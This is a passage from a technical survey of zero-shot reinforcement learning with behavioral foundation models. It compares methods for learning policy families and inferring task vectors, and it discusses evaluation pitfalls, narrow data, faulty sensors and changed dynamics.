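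Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB with ordinary FB on ten domains, eight with state observations and two with images. Each domain is one body or environment with four or five tasks. One-step FB scored higher in eight of the ten. It raised the quadruped's score from 246 to 645, the cheetah's from 271 to 378 and the robot arm's from 10 to 22, but lowered the walker's from 400 to 379. The paper gives the average gain as 24 per cent in one place and 1.4-fold in another. The ratio of one-step to ordinary FB scores averages 1.43 across the ten domains, but 1.18 without the quadruped and the robot arm.

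Other methods beat one-step FB on some domains. On the walker, ICVF, which learns features by predicting the value of reaching many different goals, had the best score, 619. One-step FB was also not the best method on navigation and manipulation tasks with state observations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards are the cause, since a reward at a single goal makes the whole task vector depend on one output of B.

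### Learning features by predicting features

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, keep the policy-dependent predictions but replace the factorisation of visits. Their method has two encoders. A state encoder e extracts what the agent needs for control, such as joint speeds, and a task encoder φ extracts the features from which rewards are built. A predictor T learns to satisfy

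T(e(s), a, z) ≈ φ(s′) + γ T(e(s′), a′, z)

This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so T estimates ψ, and the policy maximises T · z. A second predictor does the same with the encoders swapped, and its loss trains φ. The method predicts only short vectors and never reconstructs an image.

This kind of loss has a trivial solution: both encoders output zero for every state, which makes every prediction perfect. TD-JEPA guards against this by penalising correlations between features and holding the prediction targets fixed during each update. For a simplified version with linear predictors, Bagatella and colleagues prove that training does not collapse if it starts from suitable values. They also prove that training finds a low-dimensional factorisation of the policies' visits, much as FB does. Across 65 tasks and 13 datasets, TD-JEPA matched or beat earlier methods, and its advantage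 was clearest when the agent observed images.

Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) improve the method in *Sparse-TD-JEPA* with one extra line of code. They are concerned that most features are irrelevant to any given goal. Least squares still gives these features weights because they happen to correlate with the few states that have a reward, and this blurs the fitted reward around the goal.

They therefore rescale each state's features to length √d and penalise the sum of their absolute values. Because the length is fixed, the penalty can only be reduced by concentrating the features in fewer coordinates. For d = 4, both (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have length 2, but their sums are 2 and 4, so the penalty favours the first.

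The average score rose from 661 to 714 on four simulated bodies, and average success rose from 38.0 to 48.4 per cent on nine navigation, puzzle and manipulation domains. The sparse version did better than TD-JEPA in all 13 domains, but it was not always the best method. In a maze with exploratory data, it succeeded 27 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for FB.

Closer tracking of task progress by the fitted reward can't fully explain why sparse features improved success rates. In most domains, the fitted reward did track progress more closely with sparse features. In one large maze, however, the difference was not statistically significant, yet success still rose from 57 to 71 per cent. In a puzzle, the fitted reward did not track progress with or without sparse features, and success still rose from 16 to 22 per cent.

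Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, question whether learning features requires predicting the behaviour of policies. Their method, RLDP, encodes a stored state and uses the recorded actions to predict the features of the next five states. It then freezes the features and learns successor features and policies on top of them. Feature training uses only recorded actions, so a poor guess about an action missing from the data cannot distort the features.

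When the features were trained by prediction alone, those of different states became more and more alike, which reduced the range of rewards they could express. A penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated prevented this. Measuring the average similarity between the features of randomly chosen states takes little computation and can detect the problem in any of these methods.

Jajoo and colleagues compared RLDP with FB and with PSM, which learns a common basis for the state visits of many policies. With d = 512 and four seeds, RLDP averaged 586 over 16 tasks, PSM 580 and FB 576, but their scores on individual tasks differed widely. RLDP scored 733 to FB's 567 at making the quadruped jump, but 493 to FB's 977 at making the walker flip. Untrained random features averaged 170.

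RLDP had a clearer advantage on narrow data. It beat all the other methods on five of six datasets of running and hopping robots controlled by agents trained for a task. When Jajoo and colleagues added Bellman updates to the feature training, the policies got worse.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Even a perfect FB family may lack the right policy for some objectives. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. If the aim is to use both actions equally often, the best policy chooses between them at random with equal probability. Under any reward, however, always taking one of the actions does at least as well as choosing randomly, so an FB family may contain only deterministic policies.

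The aim in this example is a function of the whole occupancy measure and cannot be written as occupancy times reward. Other such aims are visiting states as evenly as possible, as ROVER does, and matching the spread of an expert's behaviour.

Soft FB adds a bonus for random behaviour to each policy's objective. The length of z, which stays below 1, sets the balance between reward and bonus. The policy acts completely at random at z = 0 and becomes nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an exact solution contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable function of the occupancy.

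The theorem does not specify which task vector z selects that policy, so the program tries 1,024 random vectors, estimates the occupancy of each resulting policy and keeps the best. Under Di Ventura and colleagues' classification, this search does not meet the strictest definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, which requires that the time to select a policy not depend on the number of policies in the family.

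Bagatella and colleagues compared the methods on seven objectives in a simple two-dimensional environment, where the best possible score was about 1. With occupancy estimates from F · B, FB averaged 0.54 and Soft FB 0.63. With estimates from a separately trained generative model of the visits, FB averaged 0.68 and Soft FB 0.89. FB improved too, which suggests that F · B can be good enough to choose actions and still predict visits poorly.

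On simulated robots, Soft FB matched FB on ordinary rewards when the bonus was small. It did much better on objectives that measured variety in both states and actions, with an entropy of 18.0 on the walker against FB's 9.9. When only the states counted, the scores were 14.0 and 12.6, so much more of the gain came from varying the actions than from reaching new states.

### Where the papers disagree

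The papers report different scores for the same methods. This table gives average scores for the walker and the quadruped, each over four tasks.

| Method | Walker, Zheng and colleagues | Walker, Nakshbandi and colleagues | Walker, Jajoo and colleagues | Quadruped, Zheng | Quadruped, Nakshbandi | Quadruped, Jajoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 228 | 770 | – | 462 | 635 | – |
| ICVF | 619 | 727 | – | 546 | 709 | – |
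| HILP | 393 | 796 | – | 352 | 695 | – |
| FB | 400 | 812 | 764 | 246 | 596 | 554 |
| TD-JEPA | 316 | 785 | – | 461 | 691 | – |
| RLDP | – | 724 | 624 | – | 665 | 613 |

FB's walker score is twice as high in Nakshbandi and colleagues' paper as in Zheng and colleagues' paper, a bigger gap than any between methods in the latter. Zheng and colleagues rewrote every method from scratch and shared settings between them where possible. Nakshbandi and colleagues used the public TD-JEPA code and tuned each method separately for each domain. One-step FB's walker score of 379 is less than half of FB's score with per-domain tuning, so its advantage over FB needs confirmation against a stronger baseline. The quadruped result is more convincing, because FB is weaker than RLDP or TD-JEPA there in every paper that compares them.

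A second disagreement concerns Bellman updates in feature learning. Jajoo and colleagues found them harmful, but in the TD-JEPA experiments it was important to predict the long-term behaviour of many policies. When Nakshbandi and colleagues tested both methods, TD-JEPA beat RLDP by 661 to 610 on the simulated bodies and by 38 to 27 per cent on the other domains. The type of data may explain much of the disagreement, since RLDP's clearest wins were on narrow datasets, where a policy is most likely to choose actions missing from the data. One-step FB is a compromise that predicts long-term visits but takes every action in its targets from the data.

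The papers also differ on how to train an encoder for images. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that the scores of FB and HILP fell sharply when images replaced exact states. On the task of making the walker stand, HILP's predicted rewards still rose with the true return when it used images, but its predicted values did so only weakly. Training the encoder separately, to predict the effects of actions, restored the link between predicted values and true return. They conclude that the encoder should not learn from the successor-feature loss, whereas TD-JEPA trains its encoders on that kind of loss and does best with images. TD-JEPA has safeguards that HILP lacks, including a second prediction loss, so one walker task is not enough to rule out training the encoder on this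 loss.

For a new project with broad data, FB with a well-tuned d is a reasonable starting point, and TD-JEPA with the sparsity penalty has the best recent scores. With narrow data, RLDP or one-step FB is safer. Tuning can matter more than the choice of method, so separate TD3 policies trained for two or three rewards on the same data are a useful comparison. If the family performs far worse than those policies, either its features don't capture the reward or its training has gone wrong. Checking how well φ · z fits the reward helps distinguish the two.

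## Finding the right policy when the wanted reward is revealed

If someone has trained a separate policy for each reward on a short list that includes the wanted reward, they only have to look up the right policy. To choose from a family of policies, they need a task vector instead, and a wrong vector selects a policy that performs well on the wrong task.

### Fitting the task vector by least squares

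When the reward has a formula, the usual method is the same least-squares fit as for successor features. With reward labels rᵢ on a sample of stored states sᵢ, it gives

ẑ = (Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ) rᵢ

FB's average of B times the reward gives the same result, apart from a rescaling.

Suppose the ring of twelve states has its two position features, with state 3 at the top and state 9 at the bottom. The wanted reward is 1 in state 3 and 0.2 in state 9. Someone labels 100 stored states, and the exploring agent seldom visited the top:

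| State | Labels | Reward | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 29 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The horizontal entry of ẑ is zero. The vertical entry is (2 × 1 − 40 × 0.2)/(2 + 40) = −0.14, so the fitted reward is highest in state 9 and lowest in state 3. The agent steps on and off state 9 for a return of 0.85, when it could have earned 4.26 at state 3.

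The average squared error of this fit is only 0.027. Any positive vertical entry would have selected the best policy, but even an entry of 0.01 raises the error to 0.037. The forty labels with a small reward outweigh the two with a large one, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not help. The failure occurs only when the sample is uneven and the features cannot reproduce the reward, which is normal with neural networks.

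### Corrections that use only stored data

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that shows what least squares leaves out. Take the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. The return it loses under the true reward is at most

(difference in expected visits from the best policy) × (largest error in the fitted reward)

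The loss is therefore zero if either factor is zero. Least squares reduces only the reward error, and it reduces the average error, not the maximum. But a badly fitted reward can still produce the right visits, as with goal 3 on the evenly explored ring.

Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. Good policies usually spend more time in high-reward states than in low-reward ones, so the fitted reward should at least rank them correctly. Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N. It starts from ẑ and minimises

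log Σ exp(−φ(s) · z) over G + log Σ exp(φ(s) · z) over N + λ · average of (φ(s) · z − φ(s) · ẑ)²

The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, the second lowers the highest ones in N, and the third keeps the fitted reward close to the least-squares fit. In the example, G contains the two labels from state 3. With λ = 10 and without the algorithm's rescaling of z to length 1, the vertical entry moves from −0.14 to 0.02, which is enough to send the agent to state 3. With λ = 30, it only reaches −0.09, and the agent still goes the wrong way.

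Tu and colleagues tested BLS with five ways of learning features and three seeds on OGBench, a benchmark of maze navigation and object manipulation in which only success earns a reward. BLS raised the average success rate for all five when the agent observed exact states, for example from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent with FB and from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent with TD-JEPA. Gains were smaller when the agent observed images. For tasks with a reward at nearly every step, Tu and colleagues put the top 5 per cent of rewards in G. BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 of these tasks with simpler bodies and 42 of 45 with a simulated humanoid. The calculation took less than a second on OGBench and 1.4 seconds for the humanoid.

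The most striking result came from varying the number of features with the number of labels fixed. The table gives success rates in one maze with HILP features.

| Features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| BLS | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Both rows use the same trained policies, so the family still contained good policies with 500 features, but least squares failed to find them. Part of the collapse that Bendib and colleagues saw with many features may therefore have come from the fitted vectors rather than from signal dilution during training.

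BLS has two weaknesses. The best λ depends on the task, with low values suiting sparse rewards and high values suiting dense ones. The ranking assumption also does not always hold, because a high-reward state is worth avoiding if the only way out leads through heavy penalties.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, correct the imbalance by changing how much each label counts. Their method, ZOL, searches for the vector that maximises

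J(z) = average over the data of w(s, a) · (r(s, a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward and the weight w is the occupancy of (s, a) under the policy for z, divided by its share of the data. With exact weights, J(z) is the policy's return up to a scale factor and a constant. On the ring, the policy that steps on and off state 3 makes 43 per cent of its discounted visits there. State 3 has 2 per cent of the labels, so each of them counts 21 times. The policy for state 9 visits its goal equally often, but that state has 40 per cent of the labels and each counts 1.07 times. Before subtracting r̄, the weighted averages are 0.43 and 0.09, and state 3 wins.

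An FB model can estimate the weights without further training by averaging F over starting states, then multiplying by (1 − γ) and B(s, a). ZOL also penalises extreme weights and large moves away from the first vector. ZOL's main weakness is its reliance on these estimates, since the Soft FB experiments suggested that F · B can predict visits poorly.

### Searching from the first guess

If the agent can act in the environment again, it can test task vectors directly. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, keep the policy network fixed and adjust only z, starting from the least-squares vector. Their method ReLA splits the Q-function into two parts:

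Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z) · ẑ + (Q-function for the leftover reward, r − φ · ẑ)

The family already predicts the first part. ReLA trains a small network on new experience to predict the second part, then moves z in the direction that increases the sum of the two predictions.

LoLA trains no new network. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw several task vectors near the current one.
2. Run each vector's policy for 100 or 250 steps from the same state, and add the family's own prediction of the discounted return after that.
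3. Compare each result with the average of the others, and move z towards the vectors that did better.

If four vectors give returns of 10, 12, 14 and 20, the last return is 8 above the average of the others, so z moves most strongly towards that vector. The method requires resetting the agent to the same state for every run, which is possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot.

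Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks, 45 of them with the humanoid, using four kinds of policy family. Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved on the first guess by about 10 per cent for the simpler bodies and 40 per cent for the humanoid. ReLA reached similar scores on the simpler bodies after 300 episodes, but its scores sometimes fell at first. Retraining the whole policy network was much riskier, and on the humanoid it wiped out the learned behaviour within a few updates.

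These gains show that the families contain better policies than the ones least squares selects. In a further experiment, searching for z with the true reward consistently gave better policies than searching with the fitted one, so errors in fitting the reward account for a good part of the lost performance.

Later comparisons are less favourable to these methods. The first row of the table gives average returns on 16 control tasks, and the other rows give percentage success rates on OGBench.

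| Test | First guess | ZOL | ReLA | LoLA | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadulaev and colleagues, control, FB | 592.5 | 627.2 | 585.8 | 616.9 | – |
| Asadulaev and colleagues, OGBench, FB | 45 | 47 | 39 | 42 | – |
| Tu and colleagues, OGBench, FB | 40.8 | 40.2 | – | – | 44.8 |
| Tu and colleagues, OGBench, five kinds of features | 28.7 | – | 20.8 | 27.7 | 35.1 |

In both papers, ReLA and LoLA lowered the average on OGBench, probably because the reward is sparse. If none of the vectors near the first guess reaches the goal, they all earn zero reward, and the search has no signal for improving the guess. On the control tasks, where most steps earn some reward, LoLA still helped, but by 4 per cent instead of 10.

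The evidence for ZOL is weaker than its first row suggests. For the control tasks, Asadulaev and colleagues report spreads over 100 runs of the trained policies, not over repeated training, so they don't show whether a newly trained family would benefit as much. Their average gain of 2 points on OGBench did not appear in the other paper's test. The effect varied widely between tasks, however. ZOL raised success from 8 to 34 per cent on a manipulation task with several objects and lowered it from 70 to 52 per cent in one of the mazes.

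No correction is best in every case, but the vectors take little compute to calculate. When the policies can be run, it makes sense to calculate the least-squares, BLS and ZOL vectors, run the policy for each for a few episodes and keep the best.

### When the agent sees the reward only by acting

Some rewards, such as a customer's rating or the price of electricity at the moment of use, have no formula. The simplest approach is to run a generic exploration policy until it has collected enough labels, then fit the vector as before. But such a policy may spend most of its time on differences that don't matter for the task or that the family can't act on.

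Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, treat the search as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The options are task vectors. Their algorithm, OpTI-BFM, refits ẑ after every reward and then runs the policy for the vector that maximises

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)), where V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

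The first term is the return the policy would earn if the current estimate were right. The second term is large when the policy would visit features the agent has rarely observed, and β sets its weight.

With one feature per state on the ring, V is a list of visit counts plus λ. Suppose λ = β = 1 and the agent is in state 0. It has entered state 3 nine times, for an average reward of 0.5, and has never entered state 9. Each goal's policy makes an expected 4.26 discounted visits to its goal. Counting only those visits, the policy for state 3 scores 0.45 × 4.26 + 4.26/√10 = 3.26, and the policy for state 9 scores 0 + 4.26 = 4.26. The agent therefore tries state 9. If it gets no reward there, that policy's score drops to 4.26/√2 = 3.01 and state 3 becomes the better choice.

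Rupf and colleagues used an FB family on four tasks each for a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, with three seeds. Within five episodes (5,000 steps), OpTI-BFM matched the policy that least squares selects from 50,000 labelled states. The tenfold difference exaggerates the saving, because 50,000 is a customary number rather than the minimum needed.

A fairer test compared data sources using equal numbers of labels. Data from OpTI-BFM and RND exploration both gave better vectors than data from randomly chosen policies in the family, and OpTI-BFM tended to need fewer labels than RND. Its advantage over a good generic explorer is therefore moderate. OpTI-BFM also earns reward while it learns, which matters if every episode uses resources. When older observations were given less weight, it could follow a target speed that changed during the run.

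For a version that changes z only between episodes, the total shortfall over n episodes provably grows no faster than d√n, ignoring logarithms, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√n. The proof assumes perfect successor features, an exact search over z and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. If the features miss part of the reward, the bound gains a term proportional to n, and the average shortfall may never reach zero.

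Bagot and colleagues proposed nearly the same formula in 2026 and tested it in a grid of 81 squares with nine features. The agent behaved optimally after about 100 to 150 noisy rewards. Labelling every square once would take 81 labels, so the method saved no labels in a world this small. The agent reduced its uncertainty about the nine features at least as fast as one that toured the whole grid, even though it never reached some corners. When a feature marks a group of squares, entering any one of them is enough to learn the feature's weight. This saves time if the reward is the same across the group, but the agent would miss a reward that exists only in an unvisited corner.

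### When the reward is in a person's head

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it, so an agent can learn a reward by asking them to judge actions. Each judgement takes up their time, but exploration needs none, so the agent can finish exploring first. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) analyses this approach. After exploring, the agent picks a small number of stored states and actions and asks a person whether each action was good or bad. It learns a reward from the answers and plans with the stored data. For another task, it asks new questions about the same data.

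To choose a question, the algorithm considers every pair of models of the person that give nearly the same answers to the questions already chosen. It picks the stored state and action on which such a pair can differ most. The choice doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch.

The number of questions needed is at most about

H · D²/Δ²

where H is the episode length, D measures the complexity of the possible response models (about d for a linear model with d features), and Δ is how far the person's accuracy exceeds one half. Someone who is right at least 80 per cent of the time has Δ = 0.3. With H = 10 and D = 10, the formula gives about 11,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 55 per cent accuracy it gives 400,000.

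Neither the size of the environment nor the wanted accuracy ε appears in this bound, because the reward can only be 0 or 1. Once the estimated probability of the answer "good" is within Δ of the truth, it falls on the correct side of one half. The label is then exactly right, and more questions would not improve it. The number of exploration episodes still grows as 1/ε².

In a small simulation, Kong and Yang needed about 70 actively chosen questions to find a 0.02-optimal policy, compared with about 200 passively chosen ones. With Δ = 0.05, finding a 0.01-optimal policy took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment. The theorem assumes that the person's response pattern belongs to the class of models the algorithm considers, and that errors are independent across questions. A person who consistently misjudges one kind of situation violates the second assumption, and repeating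 the question won't correct the error.

Judging single actions can be hard, and many people find it easier to say which of two short clips they prefer. Reward-agnostic preference-based learning collects the clips before anyone states a preference, then asks for comparisons. A common model of the answers is

Pr(person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ψ_A − ψ_B) · z))

where ψ_A is the discounted sum of features along clip A. Each answer is evidence about which side of a plane z lies on, so the best pairs are those that split the remaining possibilities evenly. On the ring with two features, four error-free answers can narrow the direction of z from 360 to 22.5 degrees, which is enough to tell apart goals spaced 30 degrees apart.

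If the person answers without error, each comparison at best halves the list of candidate rewards, so finding the wanted one among 5,000 takes at least 13 comparisons. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits of information, and finding it reliably takes about 45 comparisons. Real learners will need more than these minimums, which assume that the wanted reward is on the list and that suitable clips exist.

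### Which states to label on a small budget

Sometimes a person or a laboratory can supply accurate rewards, but only for a fraction of the data. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which states to label with rewards. Their learner fills in a default value, such as zero, for every missing reward instead of fitting a reward model, then trains a policy offline with Q-learning. The paper also mentions a 2023 method by Zhan and colleagues that selects samples for labelling but assumes a linear reward.

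They compared several rules for choosing which states to label. One samples states in proportion to how often they occur in the data, and another in proportion to how often the policy learned so far visits them. A "guided" rule begins with common states and gradually shifts to those that lead to the most valuable state found so far. The last rule samples uniformly. The table gives average returns in four small environments with 30 per cent of states labelled. The final column gives the best return that any choice of labels could achieve.

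| Environment | Common in data | Common under current policy | Guided | Uniform | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| Cliff walk | −463 | −93 | −370 | −1,275 | −84 |
| Two rooms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the graph, the tree and the two rooms, the best 30 per cent of labels work as well as a full set, but no simple rule reliably selects them. Uniform sampling does worst on the cliff and best in the two rooms, where the agent must pass through a doorway that rarely appears in the data. The results on four simplified Atari games are equally mixed.

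The best sets of labels covered states along the best path, nearby states from which an agent could recover after a slip, and states with penalties. Labelling penalties early matters because unlabelled states default to zero reward, which makes a trap look harmless. Trying every set is impractical, since choosing 25 states out of 50 means evaluating about 10¹⁴ policies. Chaudhari and colleagues came close by adding one state at a time, but that search also requires scoring every trial policy under the true reward. Without such scores, a designer who knows where the hazards and bottlenecks are should label those first and use the guided rule for the rest.

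### When no candidate matches the intention

All these methods return the best match, even if every match is bad. Suppose a person wants the agent to stay near either state 0 or state 6 of the ring, with no preference between them. With only the two position features, equal rewards at those states cancel, so no task vector can express what the person wants.

Comparisons can expose the problem. Suppose the person sees clips of the agent hovering around states 0, 3, 6 and 9. The person prefers 0 to both 3 and 9, which requires a vector whose horizontal entry is positive. The person also prefers 6 to both 3 and 9, which requires a negative entry, so no vector fits all four answers. A learner that stopped after the first two answers would have found a vector that fit them perfectly and sent the agent to state 0, even from a starting point next to state 6.

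Contradictions can also come from the person's mistakes. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time, four answers have a 59 per cent chance of including at least one error. Asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to 2 per cent per question, if the errors are independent. If the contradiction remains, the problem is probably with the candidates. For numerical rewards, the equivalent sign is a prediction error that stays large in the states the policy visits, however many labels the agent collects.

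Comparing two clips cannot reveal a fault that both share. If a robot drags its feet in every clip, the person picks the less annoying one each time and the answers fit a vector perfectly. Letting people answer "neither is acceptable" solves this with little extra effort, as long as they can see the fault. They won't see an overheating motor. They will also probably miss a rare accident, since a fault that occurs in one clip out of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 50.

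The problem is harder when the features omit the property the person cares about. An agent that chooses clips to resolve its uncertainty about the features has no reason to vary anything else. The agent in the grid of 81 squares skipped some corners for the same reason. If the clips happen to differ in the missing property, the person's answers look like noise to the agent.

Some of the clips should therefore come from outside the family, for example from stored trajectories chosen at random. If the person repeatedly prefers a stored trajectory to the selected policy, the agent has already performed a better behaviour. Trying other task vectors will then show whether the family contains anything similar. If it doesn't, the remaining option is to add the missing property to the reward, relabel the data and train a separate policy. This is possible only if the agent recorded that property while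 exploring.

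## Testing how well the policies transfer

Testing whether the selected policy works requires running it and measuring the reward it receives. This measurement can mislead in several ways. For example, a paper's abstract may report a high percentage even though the robot can barely stand.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should design the method without using the test rewards. Touati and colleagues came close to this. They tuned network sizes and learning rates by hand on the walker, using one dataset from RND exploration, and kept those settings for every method on the cheetah, the quadruped and two more datasets. They chose separate settings only for the maze. The walker scores may therefore be slightly inflated, but the cheetah and quadruped scores are a better test.

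The test rewards also have to differ in kind, because testing on only one kind can make a narrow method look general. In a side experiment, Touati and colleagues trained a network only to reach single states, then combined goals linearly to represent other rewards. In the maze, where every task is a single goal, this method achieved 84 per cent of the score of an agent trained offline on the true reward. It achieved 62 per cent on the quadruped, 17 per cent on the walker and 2 per cent on the cheetah.

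Testing on a single dataset can be just as misleading. FB averaged 690 on the quadruped's four tasks with data from APS exploration, 606 with RND data and 222 with Proto data. Comparing against a crude baseline also helps. With the RND data, successor features built on an untrained random network averaged 685 on the quadruped, more than FB, so a good quadruped score is weak evidence that a method has learned good features.

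The number of seeds determines how small a difference the test can detect. Bendib and colleagues report quadruped scores of 634 for uniform task vectors and 704 for fitted ones. The uniform score has a standard deviation of 124 between seeds. If the fitted score has the same standard deviation, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 124 × √(2/5) = 78, which is larger than the gap of 70. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 25 seeds per method.

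Finally, the test needs a baseline, usually an agent trained offline on the same data with the true reward. Comparing against this agent helps separate the failings of the family from those of the data. Touati and colleagues added a second baseline, an agent trained with the reward while acting freely in the environment, to indicate how much the data left out.

### When 80 per cent is a poor score

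FB's often-quoted 81 per cent is a share of what offline TD3 achieved on the same data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Jeen's doctoral thesis, gives a similar figure of 80 per cent for datasets of only 100,000 transitions. But FB's typical score there was 99 on a scale that nominally runs to 1,000. (The typical score is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. On some tasks, no policy can get near 1,000.)

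Individual tasks from the thesis show how much the percentage depends on the yardstick. Each dataset in the table has 100,000 transitions.

| Task and data | FB | Offline TD3 | CQL | FB as a share of TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker standing, random actions | 237 | 295 | 246 | 80% |
| Walker standing, RND | 558 | 362 | 386 | 154% |
| Quadruped standing, DIAYN | 459 | 848 | 299 | 54% |
| Maze, bottom left goal, DIAYN | 0 | 799 | 0 | 0% |

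In the first row, a typical "80 per cent" result, the walker earned less than a quarter of the possible reward. The percentage is still high because TD3 also did badly with the random data. With the full RND dataset, FB scored 928 on the same task.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the third row, FB earns 50% more than CQL but only about half as much as TD3. It is safer to train two different offline learners and compare the family of policies with the better one.

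Averaging percentages over tasks makes the problem worse, because the tasks with the weakest yardsticks produce the most extreme percentages. TD3 scored very low on the quadruped tasks with the Proto data, which moved one set of features far up Touati and colleagues' ranking even though its average quadruped score was only 280. Papers should therefore report the absolute scores of both the family and the yardstick, along with the highest possible score.

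### How many rewards a "zero-shot" result used

A "zero-shot" agent does no further training or planning once it knows the reward, but it may still need reward data. Touati and colleagues specified each of the robots' tasks with 10,000 labelled states, and gave FB the goal itself only in the maze. They call the method few-shot when it works from labels, and "truly zero-shot" only when the reward is given as a formula or a known goal.

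Reward labels take almost no time to produce if a program computes them. If a person needs five seconds for each, 10,000 labels take about 14 hours. Some methods need far fewer (FRE needs 32), so a comparison between methods should state how many labels each one uses.

Model selection can use many more rewards than the task vector does. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen tested each family every 20,000 training steps, 50 times in all, with ten episodes per task. He reported scores from the point in training that did best overall on the test tasks. At 1,000 steps per episode, these tests use 500,000 rewards per task for each seed, fifty times as many as the task vector needs.

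It also inflates the scores somewhat. If true performance were constant and each measurement had an independent error of 10 points, the best of 50 measurements would be about 22 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because neighbouring measurements resemble each other. Every method had the same advantage. A team that must choose one family to deploy can avoid the bias by setting aside a few validation rewards, using those to decide when to stop training, and reporting scores only on the others.

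### Narrow data and unreliable sensors

Most published tests use data from agents that explored widely, but real records usually come from a controller doing one job. To imitate this, Jeen trained families on data from partly or fully trained agents that made a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah run, then tested them on that same task. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, ordinary FB scored 5 overall and CQL scored 48. With the walker's best data, which included expert runs, FB scored 3 and CQL scored 102.

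FB failed even though the test did not require a new task. It probably overestimated the value of actions missing from the data, since the version of FB with a CQL-style penalty scored 82 on the same walker data and 34 overall. A family of methods that does well on exploratory data may therefore still fail on a company's logs.

Faulty sensors cause a different failure. Suppose an agent on the ring of twelve states is in state 5 and must reach state 9, so it should go right. If its sensor fails and reads 0, the agent goes left, because that is the shortest way from state 0 to state 9. The same fault can also corrupt the task vector by attaching some of state 9's labels to state 0. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls the first error state misidentification and the second task misidentification.

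Jeen tested both on the walker, cheetah and quadruped, with five seeds. One version of each environment added random noise to every measurement, and the other replaced the whole observation with zeros a fifth of the time. In five of the six cases, ordinary FB scored less than half as much as an FB family that received the true state.

The remedy is to give the agent memory. On the ring, an agent that remembers moving right from state 4 can work out that it is now in state 5. Jeen gave F, B and the policy each a recurrent network that summarised the last 32 observations and actions. This brought performance on the quadruped close to that of the family with perfect sensors. A simpler method, feeding in the last four observations and actions together, did about as well on the walker but worse on the quadruped and the cheetah. On the cheetah, it did worse than having no memory.

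Adding memory raised training time from about 6 to 20 hours per family. Transformers did worse than the recurrent networks, and training collapsed when both F and B used transformers.

### Changed dynamics

If the robot picks up a load or someone moves a wall, the transition probabilities change and the stored occupancies are wrong.

Jeen trained families on data from robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual mass and joint damping, then tested them at the usual values, which lie between the two training settings, and at doubled values, which lie outside them. Ordinary FB did well at the usual values, matching a family trained on the test dynamics for two of the three bodies. At doubled values it fell short on all three. FB with memory did about as well as the other methods or better in every test.

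On the cheetah and quadruped with doubled values, FB with memory even did slightly better than the family trained on the test dynamics. Jeen suspects that this baseline was weak because heavy robots explore less and so produce poorer data.

Other changes can't be averaged in this way. Imagine a second ring whose controls are reversed, so that *right* subtracts one. If half the data comes from each ring and nothing identifies which, both actions appear to move the agent either way with equal probability. FB then assigns both actions the same value, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, call this interference. They demonstrated it in a grid whose doors and walls moved between episodes. FB learned a sensible policy from data on either of two layouts alone, but an ambiguous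 policy from the two combined.

On the two rings, a single observed move reveals which ring the agent is on. Belief-FB, the method of Bobrin and colleagues, relies on the same idea:

1. A transformer reads a set of transitions from one environment, without rewards and in no particular order, and compresses them into a context vector h.
2. F receives h along with the task vector, so it can predict different futures for different environments. B does not receive h, because that made the results worse.
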